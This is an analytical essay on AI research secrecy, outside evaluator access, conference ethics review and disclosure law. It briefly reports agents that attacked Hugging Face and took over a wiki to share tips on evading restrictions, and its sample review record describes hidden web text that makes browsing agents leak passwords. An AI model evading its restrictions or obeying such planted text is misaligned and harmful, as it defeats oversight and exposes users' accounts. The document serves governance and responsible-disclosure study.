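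In December 2025 Wired cited four people who said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy, such as lost jobs, and preferred favourable findings. At least two members of the company's economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it puts AI into the world and people expect it to take responsibility for the outcome. OpenAI said its economists did rigorous work and that it had expanded the team's scope.

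Outsiders can't judge this case well, because the reports don't include a blocked paper that they could read, and a manager may reject an economics paper because it is weak. Still, forecasts of job losses don't show anyone how to cause harm, so a safety review would give no reason to stop them. Kwon's argument about what kind of organisation OpenAI should be may justify funding solutions, but not withholding a finished analysis.

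Companies also hold back information about their own accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers later found OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode, in which agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to exchange tips on evading restrictions. OpenAI might have had a security reason to delay releasing the details of those tips, but the owners of other wikis would have benefited from knowing about the takeover.

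Publishing safety results late can have the same effect as not publishing them. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it said the model outperformed competitors by "meaningful margins", but it didn't publish a six-page summary of the model's properties, including safety, until three weeks later. British lawmakers complained that the summary lacked substantive detail about outside testing and called the delay "a troubling breach of trust", according to Fortune (2025). DeepMind defended its conduct. If the model was safe enough to release, it's hard to see how publishing its safety results on the same day could have endangered the public.

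Selective publication misleads readers even when every published paper is accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory writes ten papers, each comparing its model with a rival's, and its model wins in five. It publishes all five wins but blocks four of the five losses. Readers see six papers, in which the laboratory's model wins 83% of the time instead of 50%. If the laboratory had instead delayed all ten papers by six months, readers would eventually have seen the full results. An embargo on everything is therefore less harmful in this respect than a rule that blocks only unfavorable results, even if the embargo delays far more papers.

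### The departures from DeepMind

Restrictions on publishing can also drive researchers away. An anonymous scientist told the *Financial Times* that not being allowed to publish was "a career killer", and the rules were the direct reason some people left, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

In August 2026 Fortune published figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks AI talent. Nolan reports that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 its share of such hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa was 49%, but by 2025–26 it was only 18.6%. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline "coincided" with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers thought the rules might have made DeepMind less attractive.

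The figures can't show that the rules caused the decline, because too much else happened in those three years. Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI laboratories in 2023 and prioritized commercial products. Competitors offered large sums of cash, or shares that could soon be worth much more. The five current and former employees who explained the departures to Fortune mentioned such offers, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. OpenAI's research and engineering staff also grew by about 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152%, compared with 27% for DeepMind. The competitors' faster growth would have reduced DeepMind's share of hires even if its researchers had been happy.

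The companies people left for are also evidence against publication rules as the main cause. Of those who left in the year before the report, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published work on AI capabilities, and OpenAI has withheld its models' designs since GPT-4. A researcher who wanted above all to publish a new training method would gain little by moving to either, though someone who wanted to publish safety research might gain more.

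A better test would compare groups within DeepMind. The reported embargo covers generative AI, so if it drove people away, losses should be greatest there. Zeki found that specialists in language models and in systems that handle several kinds of data made up 19.2% of departures but only 15.6% of hires, while DeepMind made gains in robotics. This is consistent with the embargo driving people away, but competitors also want these specialists most. Separating the two explanations would require departure rates for generative AI and robotics staff from before and after the rules changed, and preferably interviews with the people who left.

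### Who controls an outside evaluator's report

If a company can't be trusted to judge its own case, the obvious remedy is to let outsiders investigate and publish what they find. In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised something close to this. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, commits the company to "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access much like an employee's who check whether it follows its safety commitments. It says they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

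However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that in contract negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings might reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators working on their premises could take information to competitors. One source said the ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

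According to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, the sources told Reuters that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that firms new to its models need its approval for their reports at first. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said that it usually removed only secret details, and that evaluators could tell readers about any large cuts.

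The sources are anonymous, and if they were on the evaluators' side, they had an interest in publicity. But the companies' answers confirm much of the story. A right to approve a new firm's report is a form of editorial control, whatever the reason for it, and Anthropic had promised not to have such control.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic therefore appears to have kept its promise as far as METR is concerned. The announcement also says that Anthropic can't share everything with the public itself, because some information could help malicious people and some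 is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". OpenAI had given the same two reasons for GPT-4, but Anthropic at least says what kind of information is commercially sensitive and lets someone else look at it.

Anthropic also works with Accenture, which it pays. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on a company's money may soften its report without being asked, so a right to publish freely doesn't by itself make it independent.

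OpenAI set out its approach in principles published on 22 September. Under these principles, a company gets time to fix what assessors find before they publish, and may ask them to remove material (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Allowing time for fixes is ordinary coordinated disclosure, which benefits users directly. Whether the removals also benefit users depends on what the company asks assessors to remove.

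The contracts that followed in November are more specific. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research group. Transluce controls what its report says and takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI receives the report before publication and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about such models. The full version of the report goes to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

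Apollo Research negotiated a useful extra protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind its conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

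These terms give evaluators control over their conclusions but much less over their evidence, so a reader could learn that Apollo found a serious problem without learning enough to check it. That is much better than silence, because an unfavourable conclusion can prompt a regulator or journalist to ask for more. The ban on publishing about internal models is harder to defend, since outsiders have no other way to study them. OpenAI could have allowed Transluce to describe a model's behaviour without revealing how the company built it.

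Evaluators' limited access also restricts what they can publish. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of Altman's September promise of employee-level access. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

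The companies' worry about secrets is real. Another person told Reuters that what a laboratory considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, the details of a training run may show both how to build a model and why it learned to cheat. In such cases somebody has to decide whether secrecy or evaluation matters more, and the Reuters report is mostly about who will decide.

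### What can be said for the companies

A company has no general duty to publish its research. Developing a new method costs money, and a company that had to give every method away at once would probably fund less research. Google's experience with the transformer shows how expensive openness can be. Scientists outside the company have no right to its papers, though they may regret a six-month embargo. Most industries publish far less than AI companies do.

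A cautious laboratory may keep a faster training method secret both to prevent harm and to protect its commercial advantage, and the commercial reason doesn't make the safety reason false. Companies make most of the strongest models, so a reviewer who dismissed every warning from a company that might profit from secrecy would dismiss nearly all warnings.

Secrecy can also have a good effect without a good motive. If DeepMind holds back a method for six months to help Gemini, this delays its competitors as much as if it had done so for everyone's benefit. But DeepMind can use the method immediately. Its secrecy slows the companies behind it without slowing DeepMind itself, which makes the world safer only if DeepMind uses its lead to be careful. A purely commercial motive is some reason to doubt that it will.

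A company's motive for withholding research matters mainly because it helps predict what the company will do next. A company that withholds details of a flaw to protect users should publish them once users are safe, but a company protecting its sales has no reason to publish then and may have a reason not to.

### Telling the motives apart

Outsiders can judge a manager's motives indirectly, by comparing what the company does with what it would do if it wanted to protect the public.

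They can first ask whether the company has said who could do what harm with the information. Microsoft did so for its protein study, but OpenAI's phrase about GPT-4 included no such detail. If naming the harm would reveal the hazard, as Anthropic and OpenAI may fear with the cryptographic weaknesses they are withholding, the company can describe it in confidence to an independent reviewer. METR (2026) played this role on a small scale when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages and labelled each with a reason, giving intellectual property for four and public safety for one. METR read the passages and found the labels broadly accurate, though one of the four contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. It also thought that publishing the passages would not have much improved the public's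 understanding of the risk. Readers know that most of these redactions were commercial because Anthropic gave its reasons and METR checked them.

A company that fears misuse should also warn the people who can defend against it. If it says a flaw is too dangerous to publish but has warned no one who could repair it, the secrecy is protecting something other than users. This test doesn't work when the concern is acceleration, because there is nothing to repair.

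It also matters whether the delay ends and why. Commercial embargoes end too, often once the method is in a product or competitors have caught up, so an end date is weaker evidence of a safety motive than a condition tied to the danger, such as the completion of repairs.

How a review treats embarrassing results is probably the best evidence of whether it serves commercial secrecy. Whether a result flatters the company has little to do with how dangerous it is, so a safety review should block flattering and embarrassing papers at roughly similar rates when they are equally hazardous. Outsiders rarely see what a company blocked, but an evaluator with access to a log of decisions could compare the two rates.

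A final question is whether the company uses what it withholds for its own benefit. If it keeps a training method secret on the grounds that faster AI progress is dangerous, but uses the method to speed up its own progress, it is at least not acting on its stated fear. Private use is less suspicious for other kinds of information. For example, a company that finds a way around its own model's safeguards should use it to fix them.

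Some of these signs are easier for a company to fake than others. Naming a specific harm takes little effort, but publishing a damaging result hurts the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts out thinking a protective and a commercial motive equally likely. If 90% of companies with a protective motive name a specific harm, and 60% of those with a commercial motive also do, then seeing a company name one raises the probability of a protective motive from 50% to only 60%. If 80% of the protective companies treat embarrassing results fairly and 20% of the commercial ones do, seeing fair treatment raises it from 50% to 80%.

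The table applies the tests to DeepMind's reported rules and to Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview.

| Test | DeepMind's publication rules | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company name a specific harm? | None reported, apart from harm to its competitive position | Yes, attackers could find and exploit software flaws |
| Does it tell defenders? | Unknown for the disputed ChatGPT paper, and not relevant to most others | Yes, it gave them the model and reported flaws to maintainers |
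| Does the restriction end? | After six months for strategic papers, but some papers reportedly never appear | Partly, with a safeguarded public model after nine weeks |
| Does it treat embarrassing results fairly? | No, according to current and former staff | Unclear, since the public learned of the unauthorised access from Bloomberg, but Anthropic may not have known of it earlier |
| Does it exploit what it withholds? | Probably, since Google can use new methods in Gemini during the embargo | Yes, it sells restricted access |

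DeepMind's rules look mainly commercial, and the company hasn't clearly claimed otherwise. The embargo on methods is therefore a fairly ordinary form of trade secrecy, except that its end is unusually definite. The reported blocking of unflattering results is worse, because it distorts what the public knows about the safety of products people already use, and neither safety nor protecting trade secrets explains it.

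Anthropic's restriction looks mainly protective, even though the company profited from it. A company interested only in sales would probably have sold the model more widely and had little reason to give so much use away free, although the publicity was surely welcome. The mixed answers on Mythos also show why a single suspicious sign shouldn't settle the matter. Mozilla and others repaired flaws while the model was restricted, and anyone who called the restriction commercial just because Anthropic made money from it would have missed this.

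## Checking that a review was sound

When a laboratory withholds a dangerous result and no attack follows, it is hard to tell whether the review prevented one or nobody was going to attack. The benefits lost by withholding a useful result are just as hard to see. Visible outcomes can also mislead, because a careful reviewer may clear a paper that someone later misuses in an unforeseeable way, and a careless reviewer may clear fifty papers without any harm resulting. It therefore makes more sense to judge a review by whether the reviewers decided well given what they knew, and an organisation can measure several things that bear on this.

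### Signs of a sound review

Consistency is the easiest quality to measure, by giving the same paper to two reviewers who don't confer. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, ran a similar test in 2021 by sending each of 882 papers to two independent committees. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate group of ethics reviewers, who considered misuse along with privacy, bias and other concerns. Bengio, Raji and colleagues report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 23 of the originals and 22 of the duplicates, but only three papers were flagged by both committees.

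The two committees agreed on 96% of the papers, but only because both left most papers unflagged. When one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it about 13% of the time. That overlap was larger than the half a paper or so expected by chance, so the flags weren't random, but whether a paper got an ethics review depended mostly on who read it.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch, and the same method can estimate the number of problem papers. If both committees were looking for the same problem papers, and all of the papers were equally easy to notice, there would be about 23 × 22 / 3, or 169, and each committee would have caught only 13 or 14%. The true number was probably lower, because many flags were mistaken. Of the flagged papers that two ethics reviewers read, the reviewers agreed that about 35% had no ethical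 issue and disagreed about another 26%. A laboratory that reviews some of its papers twice could use this method to estimate how many hazards it misses.

Reviewers can also agree with each other and still miss hazards. Late in the process, the NeurIPS organisers searched the submissions for keywords and found unflagged papers on generating faces and voices, and others that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Biology has had a similar problem. According to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, the US government's biosecurity advisers acknowledged that earlier federal policies covered only a small fraction of the relevant research. An organisation should therefore check how much of its work reaches a reviewer.

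Leaks and the time taken to reach a decision are both worth tracking, although an organisation may not discover every leak. The slowest cases are worth examining separately, because the median wait can be one week even when one paper waited a year, and authors who expect a long wait have a reason to avoid the review.

Reviewers can test their forecasts of how long others will take to find a method by checking when someone does. Suppose a reviewer writes that nobody else will find a method for two years, and an outsider finds it in two months. One such miss proves little, but after twenty recorded forecasts the reviewer can tell whether they usually overestimate how long others will take.

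An organisation can also count how many old decisions it reconsidered on time and how often the answer changed. If a committee renews forty restrictions in a row with the same wording, probably nobody is rereading them. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue that research ethics in general should keep review before a study but add a later one, because some researchers treat the initial approval as a box to tick.

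### What conference rules have changed

In 2020, NeurIPS began the best-documented attempt to make AI researchers consider harm by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The median length was 138 words. About 10% of all papers, and 25% of theory papers, effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The statement in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper ran to more than 4,000 words and discussed misuse in detail.

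Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms for "positive" and "negative", a crude measure, and found that authors wrote more about benefits than harms in their broader impact statements. The word "malicious" appeared 113 times, so at most 6% of the statements contained it, though others may have described misuse in different words. In a small survey for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), most of the authors who responded had spent less than two hours on their statement.

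Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely. Bias came up in 24% of them and privacy in 19%, but effects on the media, mainly misinformation, came up in only 6%. Some authors argued that their paper could hardly add to misuse because similar technology was already available. That may well be right for a given paper, but readers can't check it from a two-sentence statement.

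According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the organisers sent only 13 papers to ethics advisers that year, rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory impact statement with a checklist, which asks authors whether they have discussed possible negative effects. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) then found impact statements in only 33% of papers. In a sample of 231 statements, 14% mentioned malicious users and 11% proposed a way to reduce harm, but only five described a remedy their authors had already put in place.

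Liu and colleagues also read the 96 ethics reviews that were public. Two-thirds recommended adding something to the paper, usually more discussion or documentation, and 6% recommended removing something. For an information hazard, removal usually matters more, since an extra paragraph about misuse doesn't make a working attack harder to copy. A few reviewers saw this. One asked the authors to remove an example attack, and another, reviewing an attack on privacy, wrote that a defence would ideally be available at the same time. A related problem, which Bengio and colleagues list as common, was that researchers had attacked systems in public use without properly telling the operators before publication. A conference can catch this, but by then the paper may already be online as a preprint.

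By 2026, the three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, all used some combination of ethics statements, checklists and flags. Reviewers may object to how authors release their work or anticipate misuse, as well as to the science. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such objections change the research. It studied ICLR because that conference also publishes the reviews of rejected papers. Flagged submissions to ICLR rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, partly because the conference grew.

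The team traced 446 flagged papers that ICLR rejected, or that their authors withdrew, to later public versions. In 217 of them, the authors made no observable change addressing the concern, and in another 153 they mainly changed the wording. The remaining 76, or 17%, had new methods or procedures, such as added safety tests or tighter access to data. In the 25 review histories that the team read in full, authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

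The other 83% shouldn't count as failures of review. If flags were mistaken as often as at NeurIPS in 2021, many of these authors were right to leave their methods alone. The study also misses authors who abandoned a project because of a flag or dealt with a problem before submitting. But some of the 17% might have made the same changes without a flag. The study does show fairly well that a late objection seldom leads to visible changes in the research.

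Ethics reviewers have sometimes recommended limits on distributing data or code. The journal *Science* went further when it accepted managed access for Microsoft's protein study.

### Stanford's review of grant proposals

Stanford University moved the review to the start of the project. Applicants to a large AI funding programme there must describe the risks to society and how they will reduce them, and they receive the grant only after a panel has finished its review. The panel includes professors of medicine, philosophy, political science and computer science. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year of this Ethics and Society Review, which covered 41 proposals. The panel asked for further discussion of 16 and eventually supported all of them.

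Among the 35 smaller proposals, researchers raised dual use in ten of their own statements, and panellists raised it as a new issue for eight. One team wanted to build AI that interprets satellite images and similar data for environmental purposes. It acknowledged that authoritarian states might use the AI for surveillance, but thought the added risk was small because such states could already collect the data they needed. The panel pointed out that this was an assumption and suggested gathering evidence on how people in each area are already monitored. The panel let the project go ahead without requiring a reply.

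Researchers from 23 of the 35 projects answered a survey. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. If the review influenced none of the 12 projects without a response, the share would fall to roughly 38%. In interviews covering 15 projects, four people could name a concrete change, and one was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy.

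These answers are encouraging, but they are the researchers' own opinions. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and that a few had applied partly because of the review. In the first year, applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers now also ask on the form what applicants will do about it.

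Neither the Stanford study nor the studies of NeurIPS statements show that harm fell. The NeurIPS studies measured what authors wrote, and the Stanford study mostly measured what researchers thought had influenced them. To measure harm, researchers would have to follow reviewed projects and similar unreviewed ones for years and compare them. Suppose one paper in 200 leads to detectable misuse, and review halves that rate. A study would need about 9,400 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in all of 2021. The study would have to be even larger for rarer harms, which worry reviewers most.

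### Checks and what they cost

Since nobody can easily measure the harm prevented, organisations have to rely on checks of the decisions themselves.

One way to check a review is to have outside experts examine its decisions in confidence, as METR did with Anthropic's redactions and the Cryptography Incident Review Group did with its lattice results. This takes time and money, and any of the experts might leak. They are also scarce, and Partnership on AI listed access to them as an unsolved problem in 2021. It also warned that safeguards of this kind can create a false sense of security. The parties should agree early, in the contract, on what the experts may publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had difficult negotiations with their evaluators over this.

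An expert can audit the reviews without seeing every decision. If one decision in ten was wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain at least one wrong decision 88% of the time. The sample should include published papers as well as withheld ones, because an audit of withheld papers alone could only find excessive caution.

Writing down the reason for each refusal takes little effort, though a sensitive reason needs a shorter version for other readers. The reason should be specific enough that someone could later show it was wrong, such as "no patch exists and we expect none before June" rather than "security concerns".

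An expiry date on a restriction forces somebody to reconsider the reason for it. When the date arrives, the authors may publish unless the reviewers renew the restriction and explain why. This means repeated work, and a busy committee could let a dangerous paper out by forgetting to renew its restriction. For the most dangerous results, the date should trigger a compulsory meeting instead of permission to publish.

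Authors also need to be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision. An appeal means one more person learns the sensitive details, and it takes time, which may matter if a rival is close to the same result. If only authors can appeal, the process will correct only decisions that were too strict, since authors seldom object to being allowed to publish. A colleague who thinks a release is dangerous should also be able to appeal.

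Authors can already appeal a rejection informally by sending the paper to another conference, whose reviewers don't know about the first objection. Nishi and colleagues would require authors to disclose earlier ethics flags in confidence, and an independent ethics reviewer would examine the concern without telling the other reviewers. That would stop authors from escaping a serious objection by resubmitting. But if flags are still as inconsistent as they were at NeurIPS in 2021, a mistaken one could stay on a harmless paper's record for years, so authors should be able to have it removed.

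A sealed record of the evidence, the forecasts and each reviewer's opinion helps later auditors find out what the reviewers knew. A published hash can prove that nobody has altered the record since. Auditors should read the evidence before they learn the outcome, because hindsight makes bad outcomes look predictable. The main drawback is that an archive of withheld results is an obvious target for thieves. For the worst hazards, the archive could hold the reasoning and a hash of the paper, but not the paper itself.

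The last check is public reporting. Gupta, Lanteigne and Heath (2020), in *Report prepared by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) on Publication Norms*, proposed that publishers record the papers they reject because of risk, with figures on the field and institution, and keep track of false positives. NeurIPS has published some figures of this kind. Its datasets track had 81 flagged papers in 2022, and 31 of them had confirmed ethical issues (NeurIPS, 2022). In 2023, reviewers flagged 502 papers across the conference, or 3.77% of submissions.

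Such counts need clear definitions. The 2022 post lists 419 papers for the main track and 81 for datasets, 500 in total, but a year later NeurIPS gave the 2022 total as 474. A count of refusals also means little by itself, since zero could mean that the research was harmless or that nobody reviewed it. It is more informative when published with the number of papers reviewed, the typical delay, and how many refusals were for safety or commercial reasons. A laboratory that refuses only two papers a year should publish the figures annually, so that the timing doesn't reveal which project caused a refusal.

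An organisation that lacks the resources to do all of this should start with written reasons and expiry dates. They require the fewest resources, and an auditor or an appeal panel can do little without a reason to examine.

### What the law requires

Most of these checks are voluntary. The closest legal requirements apply to the safety documents that AI companies publish about their models. California's governor signed one such law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law requires advanced AI developers to publish transparency reports and frameworks for managing risk, and it protects whistleblowers.

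*California SB 53* (2025) allows a developer to redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, the developer must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

The law therefore allows commercial secrecy but requires a company to acknowledge it. The condition "as far as the reason for secrecy allows" leaves room for vague explanations. The law firm ZwillGen warns companies against redacting so much that the documents lose their value. Lawmakers also weakened the bill before it passed. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is very little for a large AI company. They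 also dropped the requirement to publish risk assessments of models that a developer uses only internally. Summaries of those assessments go confidentially to the state's emergency services office.

The European Union's equivalent is the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Companies sign the code voluntarily, as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and material that would undermine their safety measures.

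The code doesn't require companies to explain each omission publicly, but the EU's AI Office receives the full model reports, redacted only where national security law requires it. A separate chapter on transparency also requires companies to keep technical documentation for at least ten years after a model's release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

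It would be better if the public learned why text is missing and officials could also read that text. California gives the public a reason, but perhaps nobody outside the company routinely reads what is missing. Officials in Europe can read it, though the public may never learn why it is missing.

Neither set of rules covers ordinary research papers. Under these rules, a company can withhold a paper about a new attack, or one that makes its model look bad, without giving a reason or keeping a copy for an auditor. Most university research also falls outside them. A laboratory that wants its reviews to be credible could still adopt California's written justification and five-year archive, and let an outsider see the full text, as the AI Office does.

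### A sample record

The following record is for an invented result, in which a university team finds that certain hidden text in a web page makes AI browsing agents send a user's saved passwords to a stranger. The scores use five-point scales for probability and impact, as *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* recommends. The reviewers scored the result separately, and the record keeps both sets of scores so an auditor can see where they disagreed.

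| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | A method of writing hidden web text that makes AI browsing agents reveal saved passwords |
| Decision | 7 December 2026, by two university reviewers and one outside security researcher |
| Harm named | Criminals with modest programming skills could take over email and bank accounts |
| Scores | Probability 4 and 3 out of 5; impact 3 and 3 out of 5 |
| Benefit | Developers can repair their agents, and other researchers can test theirs |
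| Chance of rediscovery | A public AI model found the method without hints in 3 of 20 attempts. The reviewers expect an outsider to find it within six months |
| People notified | Security teams at the four companies whose agents failed the test, on 1 December |
| Form of release | Coordinated disclosure, then the paper with measurements and repair advice. Only checked applicants receive the working examples |
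| Reason | The companies expect to finish repairs in ten weeks, and readers can understand the weakness without the working examples |
| Commercial interest | One author advises a company that sells a competing agent. She took no part in the decision |
| Expiry date | 8 March 2027. The authors may then publish unless the reviewers renew the embargo in writing |
| Reasons to reconsider sooner | Attacks begin, someone else publishes the method, or all four companies finish their repairs |
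| Dissent | The outside researcher would wait only 45 days, because public models can already find the method |
| Appeal | Any author or colleague may appeal to the head of research, who was not a reviewer. No appeals so far |
| Sealed copy | The research office keeps the evidence, forecasts and scores until December 2031 |
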